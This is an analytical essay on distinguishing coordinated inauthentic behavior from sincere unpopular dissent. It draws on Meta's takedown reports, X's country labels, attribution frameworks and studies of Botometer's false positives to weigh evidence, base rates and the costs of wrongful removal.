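# How AI moderators should tell coordinated inauthentic behavior from sincere unpopular dissent

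## What a moderator has to decide

Coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) is when a network of accounts acts together and deceives others about who runs it, with false identities playing a central role. Facebook introduced the term in 2018, and the large social media companies now search for these networks, partly by hand and partly with automated systems, and remove them. Many of the networks belong to influence operations, which are organized attempts to shape public opinion, often covert and sometimes on behalf of a state. In astroturfing, a related practice, a sponsor pays for a campaign and makes it look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. These networks are hard to distinguish from sincere dissent because people who hold unpopular views also organize, post in bursts and repeat each other's words.

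Suppose two groups of two hundred accounts each post "End the sanctions now" between seven and eight one evening. Most of the country supports the sanctions, which target a hostile government. The accounts in one group belong to members of a small peace campaign, whose organizer asked them that afternoon to post at seven. Some of them use nicknames because their employers would disapprove. A contractor runs the other group for a paying client. Its staff invented the names, faces and home towns, and software writes the posts.

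Contractors like this exist. In its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta describes removing 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts that people in Israel ran, probably for several paying clients. Clusters of automated fake accounts used AI to mass-produce comments that fitted the posts, to make the network's main accounts look popular. The operators called the method "Mother-Child". The network's targets ranged from candidates in France's 2026 municipal elections to the governments of Iran and Angola.

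To treat the peace campaign and the contractor differently, a moderator has to ask whether the accounts are acting together, whether they are lying about who they are, who directs them, and whether they break a platform rule. These questions are easy to confuse, and confusing them causes most of the problems in this field.

### Four questions that come apart

Acting together is a normal part of politics. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who called enlisting supporters for coordinated posting "a routine campaign practice". *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) mapped accounts that behaved alike on X and found 11 coordinated clusters. Most were doing advocacy, solidarity or humanitarian organizing, so a moderator who took coordination as a sign of harm would have been wrong about most of them. The researchers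 kept only strong links and left out small clusters, so this proportion may hold only for the most visible coordination on one subject. They also acknowledge that their signals cannot determine which clusters were inauthentic.

Similar posts do not establish that anybody coordinated. Users can converge on the same behavior independently, according to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026). If a minister announced new sanctions, two hundred strangers might well post the same four words within ninety minutes.

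The contractor differs from the peace campaign because its personas give readers false facts that they rely on: that the speaker lives in the country, that she speaks for herself, and that two hundred separate people are speaking. A nickname only withholds a name. X's rule on fake accounts, *Authenticity* (2025), doesn't require users to display their real identity and lets them keep pseudonymous accounts beside a personal one. It bans "manufactured identities" that serve disruptive or deceptive behavior. Earlier versions of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy were stricter and barred people from using more than one Facebook account, so a dissident with a second profile could break a Facebook rule without taking part in coordinated inauthentic behavior.

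Attribution is a finding about who runs or directs a network, which is separate from a finding that the network is fake. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several degrees of attribution. An investigator may know only the country the operators worked from, or may be able to tie them to an organization without knowing whether they were carrying out government policy. A procurement contract might show that the organization acts for a state. Sometimes the investigator can identify the individuals who did the work and the authority they worked under. Meta traced the Israeli network to individuals in one country and judged that they worked for hire, but did not name the clients.

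Who directs an account can also matter when nobody has invented a persona. TikTok's guidelines, reproduced in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), forbid posting on behalf of a foreign government or military without disclosing it, so a person could break the rule while using her own name and face.

The slogan itself does not help a moderator decide any of this. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of what manipulation campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech from authentic people. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Facebook's security staff have seen operations reuse real people's posts and real people unwittingly post memes that operators made. More recently, Meta removed a Russian network that promoted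 genuine Reuters and Politico articles about the Kremlin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev. A peace campaigner who repeats a state broadcaster's false claim is mistaken but authentic, and agreeing with a government does not mean she is paid by it. If a platform has a separate rule against certain false claims, it can apply that rule to her post without deciding anything about her identity.

The same behavior can break one platform's rules and not another's. In June 2020 teenagers organized on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and cancel them later, which inflated the expected attendance and left many seats empty. They coordinated and certainly misled the campaign, but Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behavior, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users. *Detection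 and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and another in which platforms disagreed about a single campaign. Google and Twitter reported takedowns of Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement, while Reddit considered the material low in quality and one-sided but found no violation of its rules.

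### How Meta's rule took shape

Facebook first used the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB) in July 2018, when it announced further action against the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization that had exploited the platform to influence the 2016 US presidential election. That November, *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns* (Gleicher, 2018) applied the term to people or organizations that work together to set up networks of accounts and Pages to deceive others about who they are or what they are doing. Read literally, that definition is broad and could include a pressure group that is evasive about its plans.

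In October 2019, Facebook narrowed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior to operations in which fake accounts were central. Gleicher also explained then how the company's response would vary. For a domestic, non-government campaign, Facebook would remove every account directly involved, including authentic ones. For a campaign by a foreign actor or on behalf of a government, it would remove every property connected with the operation and with the people and organizations behind it. Gleicher also wrote that Facebook acts on behavior and not on who the actors are, which is slightly at odds with a heavier penalty for foreigners and governments. The two positions are consistent if deception determines whether there is a violation and who directs the campaign determines how severe the response is.

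A year later, in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher separated coordinated inauthentic behavior from a lesser category, inauthentic behavior, which mostly means boosting content's distribution, often to make money. Merchandise sellers, for instance, had been using US political issues to draw people to their sites, which a casual observer could mistake for a political operation.

Meta now defines inauthentic behavior as complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, Pages or other assets controlled by the same person or people, with the goal of deceiving Meta or its users or evading enforcement. Coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) is the particularly sophisticated form, in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or appear authentic. If the operators are in a different country from their audience, Meta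 calls it foreign interference. Meta says it applies these rules "agnostic of content or ideology". Where operators have infiltrated or co-opted a real community, Meta may remove the operators and leave the uninvolved members alone.

An earlier definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current one does not, so a moderator applying it has one less reason to look at what the accounts are talking about.

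X prohibits coordinated inauthentic activity that artificially influences conversations, but expressly allows people to coordinate authentically for or against a cause. *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour* (Pegum, 2024) says that TikTok's rule applies only if the accounts are all three of coordinating, misleading users or the platform's systems, and trying to manipulate public debate. The peace campaign should be safe from the rule on covert networks on all three platforms, although its members could still break X's spam rule by repeatedly pasting the same slogan.

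### The evidence, and who can see it

Five kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and access to them is very uneven.

| Evidence | The platform | An outside researcher | An AI system reading posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: words, images, links | Yes | Public posts | Yes, and often nothing else |
| Timing and shared actions | Yes | Partly, where data access allows | Only if someone supplies the times and the other accounts |
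| Account history: age, old names, changes of language | Yes | Public traces | Only what comes with the post |
| Technical traces: logins, devices, payments | Yes, for its own service | Rarely | No, unless the platform passes them on |
| Off-platform evidence: chats, contracts, website records | Some, through investigators and tips | Often | No, unless it can search for them |

Timing is easy to observe, which can lead moderators to rely on it too much. Smith and colleagues argue that identical wording published by several channels minutes apart strongly suggests a synchronized system. Their example is a set of Telegram channels that carried regional branding and relayed Russian-linked material, and the inference seems fair there. It is much weaker for two hundred individuals, since a single message from the peace campaign's organizer would produce the same pattern.

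Account history is better evidence of deception. In *The Authenticity Assessment*, Grégoire (2021) lists signs that an outside investigator can check, such as abrupt changes of language, stolen profile pictures, patterned usernames and automated posting. His organization, EU DisinfoLab, investigated one network that used the names of dead people and defunct organizations. Grégoire notes that none of these signs is proof alone, since some people write in several alphabets and plenty of bloggers use a tool to post automatically. Accounts can also look genuine individually and still be coordinated. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared 1,140 coordinated bots with 1,140 genuine users and found that the two groups had similar distributions on its measure of change in each account's actions. The bots were detectable by their similarity to one another.

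Generative AI has made a plausible history easier to fake. Every CIB network in Meta's August 2026 report used it in some form, and one Russian network gave its invented people matching photographs, videos, biographies and research articles. Meta says it still finds networks through behavior, technical indicators and links between accounts. That is probably true, but Meta can only report on the networks it caught.

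Technical traces and payment records come closest to showing that accounts are under common control. TikTok looks for accounts that share devices or conceal their real location. Smith and colleagues rate financial evidence as often the strongest for attribution but also the hardest to obtain, because it usually takes a company's cooperation or a legal order. Technical traces can mislead, since a family or a campaign office may innocently share one connection, and coordinated operators can hide their links. Meta removed an Iranian network whose operators used proxy connections and clean devices to minimize overlaps.

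Evidence from elsewhere on the internet can establish who was talking to whom. In September 2024 TikTok disrupted 42 accounts aimed at German politics after finding that they coordinated through an outside messaging platform, as Pegum reported. But a chat group is evidence only of coordination, and the peace campaign has one too.

Outsiders therefore have difficulty checking a platform's verdict. Most public attributions depend on platform data, according to NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, and Smith and colleagues complain that platforms do not publish the technical data behind their attributions. Meta shares data from removed networks with qualified researchers through an archive, but only after deciding to remove them.

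An AI system that reads posts is worse off than either, because it works mainly from content, the kind of evidence least relevant to the four questions. TikTok has begun to use large language models to interpret language in moderation, and relies on separate technology to examine how accounts operate. A model given only the sanctions slogan cannot tell the campaigners from the contractor. Adding timestamps would help it judge coordination but would not make the lie easier to detect.

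### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a genuine account that a moderator judges to be fake or state-run, such as a peace campaigner's account that is removed by mistake. A false negative is an operation's account that passes as genuine. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to an operation, so when precision is low, many flagged accounts belong to innocent people. Recall is the share of the operation's accounts that the detector flags. Raising one usually lowers the other. A moderator who acts only on shared devices and payment records will seldom flag a genuine volunteer, but will miss a paid contractor who is careful not to leave that evidence.

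The base rate is the share of examined accounts that belong to an influence operation. When it is low, even a good detector can flag mostly genuine people. Pegum describes influence operations as relatively rare compared with spam and fake engagement. TikTok removed over 70,000 accounts under its covert influence policies in 2024 up to early December, while its automated systems prevented the creation of more than 700 million fake accounts in the first half of that year. These figures count only what TikTok caught, so they do not give the base rate, which also depends on which accounts the moderator examines. It will be higher among accounts that an investigator has already tied to a known contractor than among everyone who posted about sanctions on a given day.

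### From no action to naming a government

A moderator can take no action, or wait and keep watching. X can lock an account until its owner supplies a phone number or solves a puzzle, which gathers evidence and takes a real person only a few minutes. This would stop a crude script, but probably not a contractor with staff and many phones. As stronger measures, platforms warn users, require changes to a confusing profile, remove fake likes and followers, suspend features such as direct messages, or keep posts out of search results and recommendations. X may also ask someone with several offending accounts to choose one to keep, then suspend the others.

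Even a seemingly mild measure like reduced reach can considerably affect dissent, particularly if the user never learns of it. TikTok may make posts harder to find while it is still reviewing whether an account works for an undisclosed foreign entity, so a genuine critic could lose an audience during the week when the argument matters.

The next steps are permanent suspension of an account, removal of a whole network and, at Facebook under the 2019 rules, a ban on an organization that exists mainly to run manipulation campaigns. These steps need good evidence of deception as well as coordination, and platforms have removed real activists by mistake.

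Public attribution is different because it makes a claim about somebody outside the platform. The platform has to determine who directs the accounts and, ideally, state how confident it is. The British government's scale, which Smith and colleagues cite as an example, pairs words with percentages, so that "highly likely" means a probability of 80 to 90 percent. A platform can restore an account after a successful appeal, but an accusation is much harder to take back. Carnegie Endowment (2022) warned that a wrong one could lead governments to impose sanctions on mistaken grounds or shift public debate just before a vote.

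## How platforms prove an operation: Meta's takedown reports and X's country labels

A takedown report is a platform's published account of a network it has removed. Meta has issued these reports since 2017, and in December 2025 it switched from quarterly to twice-yearly reports. For each network, Meta states where the operators worked, whom they targeted, how many accounts and Pages it took down, how many users followed them, and how much the operators spent on advertising and in which currencies. It then describes the invented people and their political line in a paragraph or two. It usually adds a sentence on how the investigation began and another linking the network to a country, a company or, less often, a government body.

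Meta also publishes "threat indicators", traces that other investigators can search for. In the May 2025 edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report*, the indicators for a network aimed at Romanian politics include the names of its accounts on X, TikTok and YouTube, but for Facebook they give only a count, "658 accounts". Outsiders can therefore look up the network on the other three services but not on Facebook, whose staff made the finding. In the same appendix, Meta warns that sharing an operation's links or engaging with them is not enough to attribute an account to the operation without corroborating evidence. This warning applies, for example, to a peace campaigner who reposts an article from a front website.

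### An Iranian network, from discovery to return

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026) follows one Iranian network through the "kill chain", Meta's term for the steps by which operators acquire accounts, disguise them, look for an audience and try to survive removal. Meta assesses that the operation began on X in 2024, with dozens of fake American personas that shared one another's posts. It spread to Instagram, where it was addressing English-speaking audiences by the summer of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta removed the network in the last quarter of 2025.

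Meta says its investigators were looking into suspected coordinated inauthentic behavior in the region, and also that its automated systems detected the operation early. Both can be true, but a reader cannot tell whether the software led the investigators to the accounts or the other way round.

The operators built two tiers of accounts. They gave the "creators" jobs, interests and life stories. One persona was a political scientist from the US who supposedly held a doctorate, another campaigned for women's rights, and a third drew satirical cartoons in Albania. AI-generated portraits showed the same face in several photographs. The operators also invented a media brand, Insighted 360. A larger group of cruder "amplifiers" liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts.

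Much of the material consisted of reshared posts by real, prominent pro-Palestinian users. The creators added captions and tagged the original writers, probably hoping for a repost. A moderator who grouped accounts by the posts they had in common would have put the fake political scientist in the same group as the genuine activists.

Meta took action against 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 294 Instagram accounts. About 15 accounts followed the Pages and about 41,000 followed the Instagram accounts, yet Meta says the network drew negligible engagement from authentic communities. Both can be true if most of the followers were inactive or fake, but Meta does not break down the follower count.

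The operators soon came back and were less careful. Some new accounts commented on protests and government crackdowns inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and stayed almost silent, probably because they were being held in reserve. Hardly any of the new accounts posted original material. Automated systems removed some of them, and staff removed the rest.

Meta gives good evidence of deception. It shows screenshots of the personas, describes the division of labor and identifies counterparts on X. It gives much less evidence of who was responsible. Meta found "signals that linked the activity to individuals in Iran", but does not say what the signals were, how many of the 294 accounts each one covered, or who the individuals are. It describes the operators' precautions in more detail than its own evidence, noting that such actors may use clean devices and route their traffic through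 cloud or proxy servers (machines that pass on a connection and hide where it started). Meta has an obvious reason to withhold the signals, since publishing them would help the next network avoid detection. But the heading "Iranian Influence Operation" could easily lead a reader to assume that the government was in charge, when Meta's stated finding is only that the activity was linked to people in Iran.

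Meta sometimes discloses more. In December 2025 it attributed the long-running Endless Mayfly campaign to the International Union of Virtual Media, a US-sanctioned propaganda group with close ties to the Iranian government. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), investigators found a technical pattern that public searches showed to be exceedingly rare, and it led them to an Iranian web designer who had run a core part of a network Meta disrupted nearly ten years earlier. An outsider could at least repeat the searches. In the March 2026 edition, Meta also expressed "high confidence" that one Russian network belonged to Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator with a public history of government-related contracts. That history is only background, however, and Meta does not publish the evidence linking the company to the accounts.

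### The counts

The first six rows of the table list every network that Meta reported removing in the last quarter of 2025. The other rows come from earlier and later reports, including the August 2026 edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). The follower and advertising figures are Meta's approximations.

| Origin and target | Facebook accounts | Pages | Instagram accounts | Page followers | Instagram followers | Ad spending | Source |
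|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, aimed at the US | 8 | 2 | 294 | 15 | 41,000 | none | Meta, March 2026 |
| Pakistan, domestic | 23 | 8 | 14 | 64,000 | 5,000 | $3,000 | Meta, March 2026 |
| Russia, aimed at sub-Saharan Africa | 37 | 29 | 0 | 30,000 | none | $7,000 | Meta, March 2026 |
| Russia (Ruposters), aimed at about 20 countries | 52 | 134 | 35 | 238,000 | 36,000 | $49,000 | Meta, March 2026 |
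| China, aimed at Taiwan | 154 | 23 | 1 | 93,000 | not given | $15,000 | Meta, March 2026 |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | 367 | 3 | 360 | 4,000 | 34,000 | $400 | Meta, March 2026 |
| Romania, domestic | 658 | 14 | 2 | 18,300 | 40 | $177,000 | Meta, May 2025 |
| Russia, aimed at sub-Saharan Africa through local freelancers | 67 | 70 | 0 | 621,400 | none | $107,300 | Meta, December 2025 |
| India, domestic | 59 | 11 | 152 | 102,100 | 74,400 | $3,600 | Meta, December 2025 |
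| Russia, aimed mainly at France through a fake think tank | 7 | 9 | 8 | 200 | 200 | $6,400 | Meta, August 2026 |
| Iran, aimed at the US (a separate network) | 4 | 0 | 31 | none | 79,400 | not given | Meta, August 2026 |

The number of accounts is a poor guide to the size of the audience. Just 67 accounts ran the Pages with the largest following. The 658 accounts in Romania had less than a thirtieth as many followers, despite a much bigger advertising budget, and most of their comments on politicians' and news outlets' posts got no response from genuine users. The second Iranian network's 31 Instagram accounts had nearly twice as many followers as the first network's 294.

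The table also shows that foreign origin is a poor test for an operation, because the Pakistani, Romanian and Indian networks targeted their own countries. Meta attributed the Pakistani one to the public relations wing of the country's military. Its personas were journalists and activists with Balochi names, stolen portraits and Balochi flags. They praised the central government while posing as members of a minority that might dissent from it.

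### A very small part of all fakery

Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 5 percent of Facebook's daily users in the last quarter of 2025. It acted against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts that quarter, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation. The six networks it removed that quarter contained 641 Facebook accounts, or about one for every 1.7 million fake accounts it acted against.

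That ratio exaggerates the difference, because Meta catches many fake accounts within minutes of their creation, whereas an operation may maintain a persona for years. Accounts in active use make a fairer comparison. In its second-quarter earnings presentation, Meta (2026) estimated that under 5 percent of daily users across all its apps in late 2025 were solely "violating" accounts, such as bots and spam. There were 3.58 billion daily users, so the ceiling is roughly 180 million. The six networks had 1,345 accounts on Facebook and Instagram together, fewer than one in 100,000 of that number. Even if Meta had missed 99 accounts for every one it found, influence operations would have made up less than a tenth of one percent of the 180 million.

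All of these estimates are uncertain. Reviewers assess a limited sample of accounts, using what Meta calls significant judgment, and Meta attributed the latest rise in its violating-account estimate to a change of method. Its Facebook figures for the first two quarters of 2025, 3 and 4 percent, were shares of monthly users, so they aren't directly comparable with the later ones. Meta also uses "fake" broadly. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts a personal profile made for a business or a pet as fake, and notes that many of the harmful accounts belong to spam campaigns run for money.

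Proof that an account is fake barely raises the chance that it belongs to an influence operation, because the typical fake account is used to sell something. In the August 2026 edition, Meta described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell or use once they had aged. That is more than a hundred times the roughly 4,300 Facebook and Instagram accounts in all 28 networks across the four editions. The two kinds of fake account can overlap, since one Russian-backed operation appears to have bought some of its profiles from account farms.

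### What a takedown report cannot show

Meta's reports cover only the networks it found, so they can't show what share of all networks it catches. They do suggest that it misses a considerable number. The Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan was active from 2022 until the end of 2025. Several investigations began with tips from outsiders: analysts at Google pointed Meta to part of an Iranian network in early 2025, and OpenAI supplied the lead on the Russian think tank. Meta acknowledges that it can see only activity on its own services.

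Wrongful removals are just as hard to see. Meta publishes an error rate for ordinary content moderation. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it estimated that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. By the middle of 2026 the averages were around 91 and 92 percent, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). A software bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled false positives. These figures cover posts, mostly judged very quickly, so they don't apply to network takedowns, which specialists investigate over weeks or months and which may well be far more accurate. Meta's reports don't include an accuracy rate for takedowns or the number of removed users who appealed or won.

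Platforms seem most likely to make errors when they separate operators from bystanders. Meta said that most of the freelancers in the African network probably did not know they were working for Russians. It removed them for evading its advertising rules and using fake accounts to return. In the same edition, Meta announced its protection for genuine communities that operators have infiltrated. The change is sensible, and it suggests that the old policy had sometimes caught such communities.

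Even the totals are hard to check. In May 2026 Meta (2026) told a committee of the British Parliament that the six networks in its March report had comprised about 1,450 Facebook accounts, 199 Pages and 704 Instagram accounts. The case descriptions add up to the same numbers of Pages and Instagram accounts, but to only 641 Facebook accounts. The larger figure may include accounts that Meta removed when the operators returned, or it may be a mistake. Outsiders can't tell which, though the difference matters little because even 1,450 is one account for every 760,000 fake accounts.

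### The end of shared datasets

For a few years, platforms, especially Twitter, partly remedied this by giving researchers the posts from networks they had removed, and the researchers published their own analyses. Renée DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026) describes this work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which produced more than 70 such analyses between 2019 and 2024. The networks studied included some linked to Russia, China and Iran, and one run by Pentagon contractors.

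Twitter's technical data might give it confidence that a network operated from China, but did not always establish who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. The researchers had no such data but could follow an operation across several platforms. According to DiResta, their evidence sometimes supported Twitter's description and sometimes did not. Their work was therefore a check on the company, but a limited one, because they could not identify a wrongly removed account if the only evidence against it was a login record.

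The arrangement ended for political as well as commercial reasons. The Observatory closed under pressure from politicians who accused it of helping to censor Americans. The government also defunded the State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose job was to counter foreign propaganda. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, says the center was deeply involved in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election, through a partnership that DiResta helped to run. DiResta replies that the center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The partnership passed nine to platforms, which made their own decisions and ignored some of what it sent. She is defending her own work, and her numbers come from one project. Still, critics worried about viewpoint bias have lost something too, because outside researchers were among the few people who could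 notice it.

Meta still runs its archive for qualified researchers. X now discloses much less than Twitter did. DiResta writes that X's August 2026 announcement of a suspected Chinese bot farm revealed little beyond the accounts' existence.

### Effort and impact in the 2022 midterms

Twitter made its last big release of data for outside review on October 26, 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. It gave a consortium of researchers six datasets from inauthentic networks aimed at the US midterm elections. Twitter's staff had connected three of the datasets to China and three to Iran. The Stanford group and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis on November 1.

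The six networks produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84 percent, received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements. Real Americans overwhelmingly dominated the conversations the operators were trying to enter. DiResta's summary is that evidence of an operation's effort does not show that it had an impact.

Likes are a crude measure, since people can be influenced by a post without liking it, and a network that fails on Twitter may do better elsewhere. The datasets also contain only operations that Twitter caught, which may have been the clumsier ones. Still, if most operations of this sort reach almost nobody, leaving one up for another week while an investigator looks for better evidence usually does less harm than wrongly suspending a real campaigner in the last week before a vote, which cuts her off from her whole audience when it matters most. This reasoning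 fails for exceptions such as the Pages with 621,400 followers, so reach is worth checking before deciding how fast to act.

### X's country labels

In November 2025, X began showing everyone some evidence of where accounts are located. Selecting the joining date on a profile opens a panel called "About this account", which shows the country or region where the account appears to be, how many times its username has changed, and which country's app store it uses. X derives the location mainly from the IP addresses the account connects from. Users can choose to display a broad region instead of a country.

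Readers soon found that several popular accounts in the style of American Trump supporters carried foreign labels. Ivanka News, a fan account, showed Nigeria, America First showed Bangladesh, and MAGA Nation showed Eastern Europe. The labels were useful to many readers as the first hard sign that an account they took for a fellow American's might be run from another continent.

The labels were also wrong in many cases. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, and the label may then name the server's country. X warns readers when it suspects a VPN, and says that recent travel can distort the result. At first the panel also showed where the user had created the account, but X withdrew that item within days because the old data were unreliable. X labeled one journalist reporting from Gaza as being in Poland, and he responded by posting video of himself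 among the ruins. Meta similarly warns investors that, in its own figures, a user may appear to be at the location of a proxy server.

Even when a foreign label is accurate, whether the account is deceptive depends on what it has told its readers. Anyone in Lagos may run a fan page about an American family, but someone who has always connected from Lagos while describing a childhood in Ohio and a vote in the last election is lying about something readers rely on. An account named America First falls somewhere between the two. Some of these accounts are probably run for money, since X shares revenue with users whose posts attract attention, and a person can pursue that income without the backing of an employer or a government.

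A foreign location is even weaker evidence that a foreign state is involved. In August 2026 Meta described a deceptive network with fake journalists and news sites that criticized politicians it considered pro-Russian. Meta traced the network to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria and named no government. The network aimed at Azerbaijan was run by Azerbaijanis in Iran and Germany, so a country label on some of its accounts might have suggested a link to the German government.

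Operators with the most to hide can choose their country label by connecting through addresses in another country. The second Iranian network in the table connected exclusively through American and Canadian addresses. The network aimed at Taiwan used Taiwanese proxies and paid for some of its advertising in Taiwanese dollars. If X's system had taken those addresses at face value, it would have labeled the first network American or Canadian and the second Taiwanese. The Cameroonian freelancer who ran two news brands, probably for employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT, would have had an accurate African label that did not reveal the Russian connection. This kind of location evidence works best against people who did not expect anyone to check, and it will presumably catch fewer of them each year.

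In some countries, a domestic label can even be a sign of government ties. Iran blocks X, so ordinary Iranians reach it through VPNs and often appear to be abroad. When X introduced the labels, Iranians noticed officials and well-connected journalists whose profiles did say Iran, and took this as evidence that they had the unfiltered internet access the state grants to favored people. A moderator who trusted domestic labels and doubted foreign ones would have favored the government's side on Iranian politics.

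Country labels put exiles and other members of a diaspora at the most risk. Suppose one member of the peace campaign fled the sanctioned country ten years ago and now lives in a third country. She writes about sanctions because her parents cannot get medicine. Her label is correct, but it gives opponents a reason to call her a foreign agent. The government she fled may also learn from it where she lives. The regional setting reduces that danger but may look evasive to suspicious readers. The VPN warning may look evasive too, even on the account of a dissident who is still inside the country and uses a VPN to avoid prison.

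A country label therefore justifies a closer look when it has for months contradicted a specific claim the account has made, with no sign of a VPN. Investigators would then need the platform's technical and payment records. Moderators should not remove an account or reduce its reach based on the label alone.

In October 2026 X said it had suspended about 13,000 accounts. That is roughly three times as many as in all 28 of Meta's networks combined, but the two numbers are comparable only if all 13,000 accounts belonged to an influence operation. The total doesn't show whether they did, or how many of the users were real people. In 2022 researchers could at least read what the suspended accounts had posted.

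## Bot scores and the Hamilton 68 list

Researchers and journalists outside the platforms have never had the login and payment records that Meta and X hold, so they have built tools that use public data. Two of these tools strongly shaped the public's idea of fake accounts. Botometer scored how closely a Twitter account resembled an automated one. Hamilton 68 tracked about 600 accounts and displayed what they were promoting, as a guide to Russian influence. Both cast suspicion on many genuine people, and an AI moderator could easily make the same mistakes.

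### How Botometer scored an account

A team at Indiana University released the tool in May 2014 as BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, described a service that used more than a thousand features to measure how similar an account was to known bots. The features covered the user's profile, friends, retweet network, posting times, wording and emotional tone.

Its core was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each classify an account through a series of tests on its features. The training algorithm chooses those tests using accounts that people have already labeled as bot or human. The bot score was the share of trees that classified the account as a bot. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) reports that the training collection held 57,155 bots and 30,853 humans by 2019.

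The labels were a weak point. The largest batch of accounts labeled as bots came from researchers who set up accounts that posted gibberish and then collected their followers, on the theory that no human would follow them. Yang and colleagues say later analysis confirmed that these followers were bots. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, object that the original researchers called them "content polluters" and did not claim that they were automated. They add that some accounts were labeled bots because they had joined "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain an audience quickly. A classifier trained on such labels could learn to treat activism as a sign of automation.

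Many users also misread the score. If an account scored 0.3, they took this to mean a 30 percent chance that it was a bot, which a share of trees does not tell them. In May 2018 the team adjusted the scores to match the proportions of bots in the training data and displayed them on a scale from 0 to 5. It also added a separate figure, the Complete Automation Probability, which takes account of how common bots are. It comes from Bayes' theorem:

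P(bot | S) = P(S | bot) × P(bot) / [P(S | bot) × P(bot) + P(S | human) × (1 − P(bot))]

Here S is the account's score, P(S | bot) and P(S | human) are how often bots and humans receive that score, and P(bot) is the base rate of bots. Roughly half of the training accounts were bots, but the team assumed that bots made up only 15 percent of Twitter. Under that assumption, an account whose score would give it a 90 percent chance of being a bot in a half-and-half population has about a 61 percent chance.

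This was an improvement. Yang and colleagues explained that without the base rate, users would overestimate the number of bots. But the 15 percent was the top of a 9 to 15 percent range that members of the same group had estimated in 2017. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that the group made that estimate with an earlier version of Botometer and did not verify the results by hand. Any error in the earlier version could therefore carry over into the new version's correction.

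### Checking the flagged accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the third version of Botometer on 4,134 accounts that they thought were clearly human or clearly bots. The sample included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, openly labeled bots, and a set of accounts that Botometer's developers had annotated. They requested every account's score daily for three months in 2019.

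They then resampled the accounts so that 15 percent were bots and applied a strict cutoff of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had used. Of the accounts above the cutoff, 59 percent were bots, and the cutoff missed about 80 percent of the bots. When the human accounts belonged to German politicians, only 24 percent of the flagged accounts were bots.

The 41 percent is the share of flagged accounts that are genuine, not the false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine accounts that a detector flags. The false-positive rate, calculated from the other numbers, is only about 2.5 percent for the full set and 5.6 percent for the German one. A detector can classify more than 97 percent of genuine accounts correctly and still produce a list in which two-fifths of the accounts are genuine.

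Scores also changed over time. During the three months, 27 percent of the labeled bots in the main collection and 7 percent of the German politicians scored above the cutoff on some days and below it on others. A moderator who relied on a single day's score would have classified some of these accounts differently depending on the day.

Gallwitz and Kreil first tested Botometer on accounts known to belong to humans. At the commonly used cutoff of 0.5, it flagged 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4 percent in May 2019. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had meanwhile added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. In May 2019, the tool also flagged 12 percent of Nobel laureates, 17.7 percent of Reuters journalists and 35.9 percent of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It classified 60.7 percent of the bots in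 one public collection as human.

Lists of politicians and laureates are a poor guide to ordinary users, so Gallwitz and Kreil also examined accounts that Botometer-based studies would have counted as bots. A study of the 2017 German election had estimated that 9.9 percent of the followers of seven political parties were social bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same 0.76 cutoff, Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 accounts, or 51.8 percent. They checked the posts, replies, timing and software of every 2,500th flagged account, 109 in all, and found no social bots. More than a fifth of the 109 accounts had posted exactly once, including one belonging to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account.

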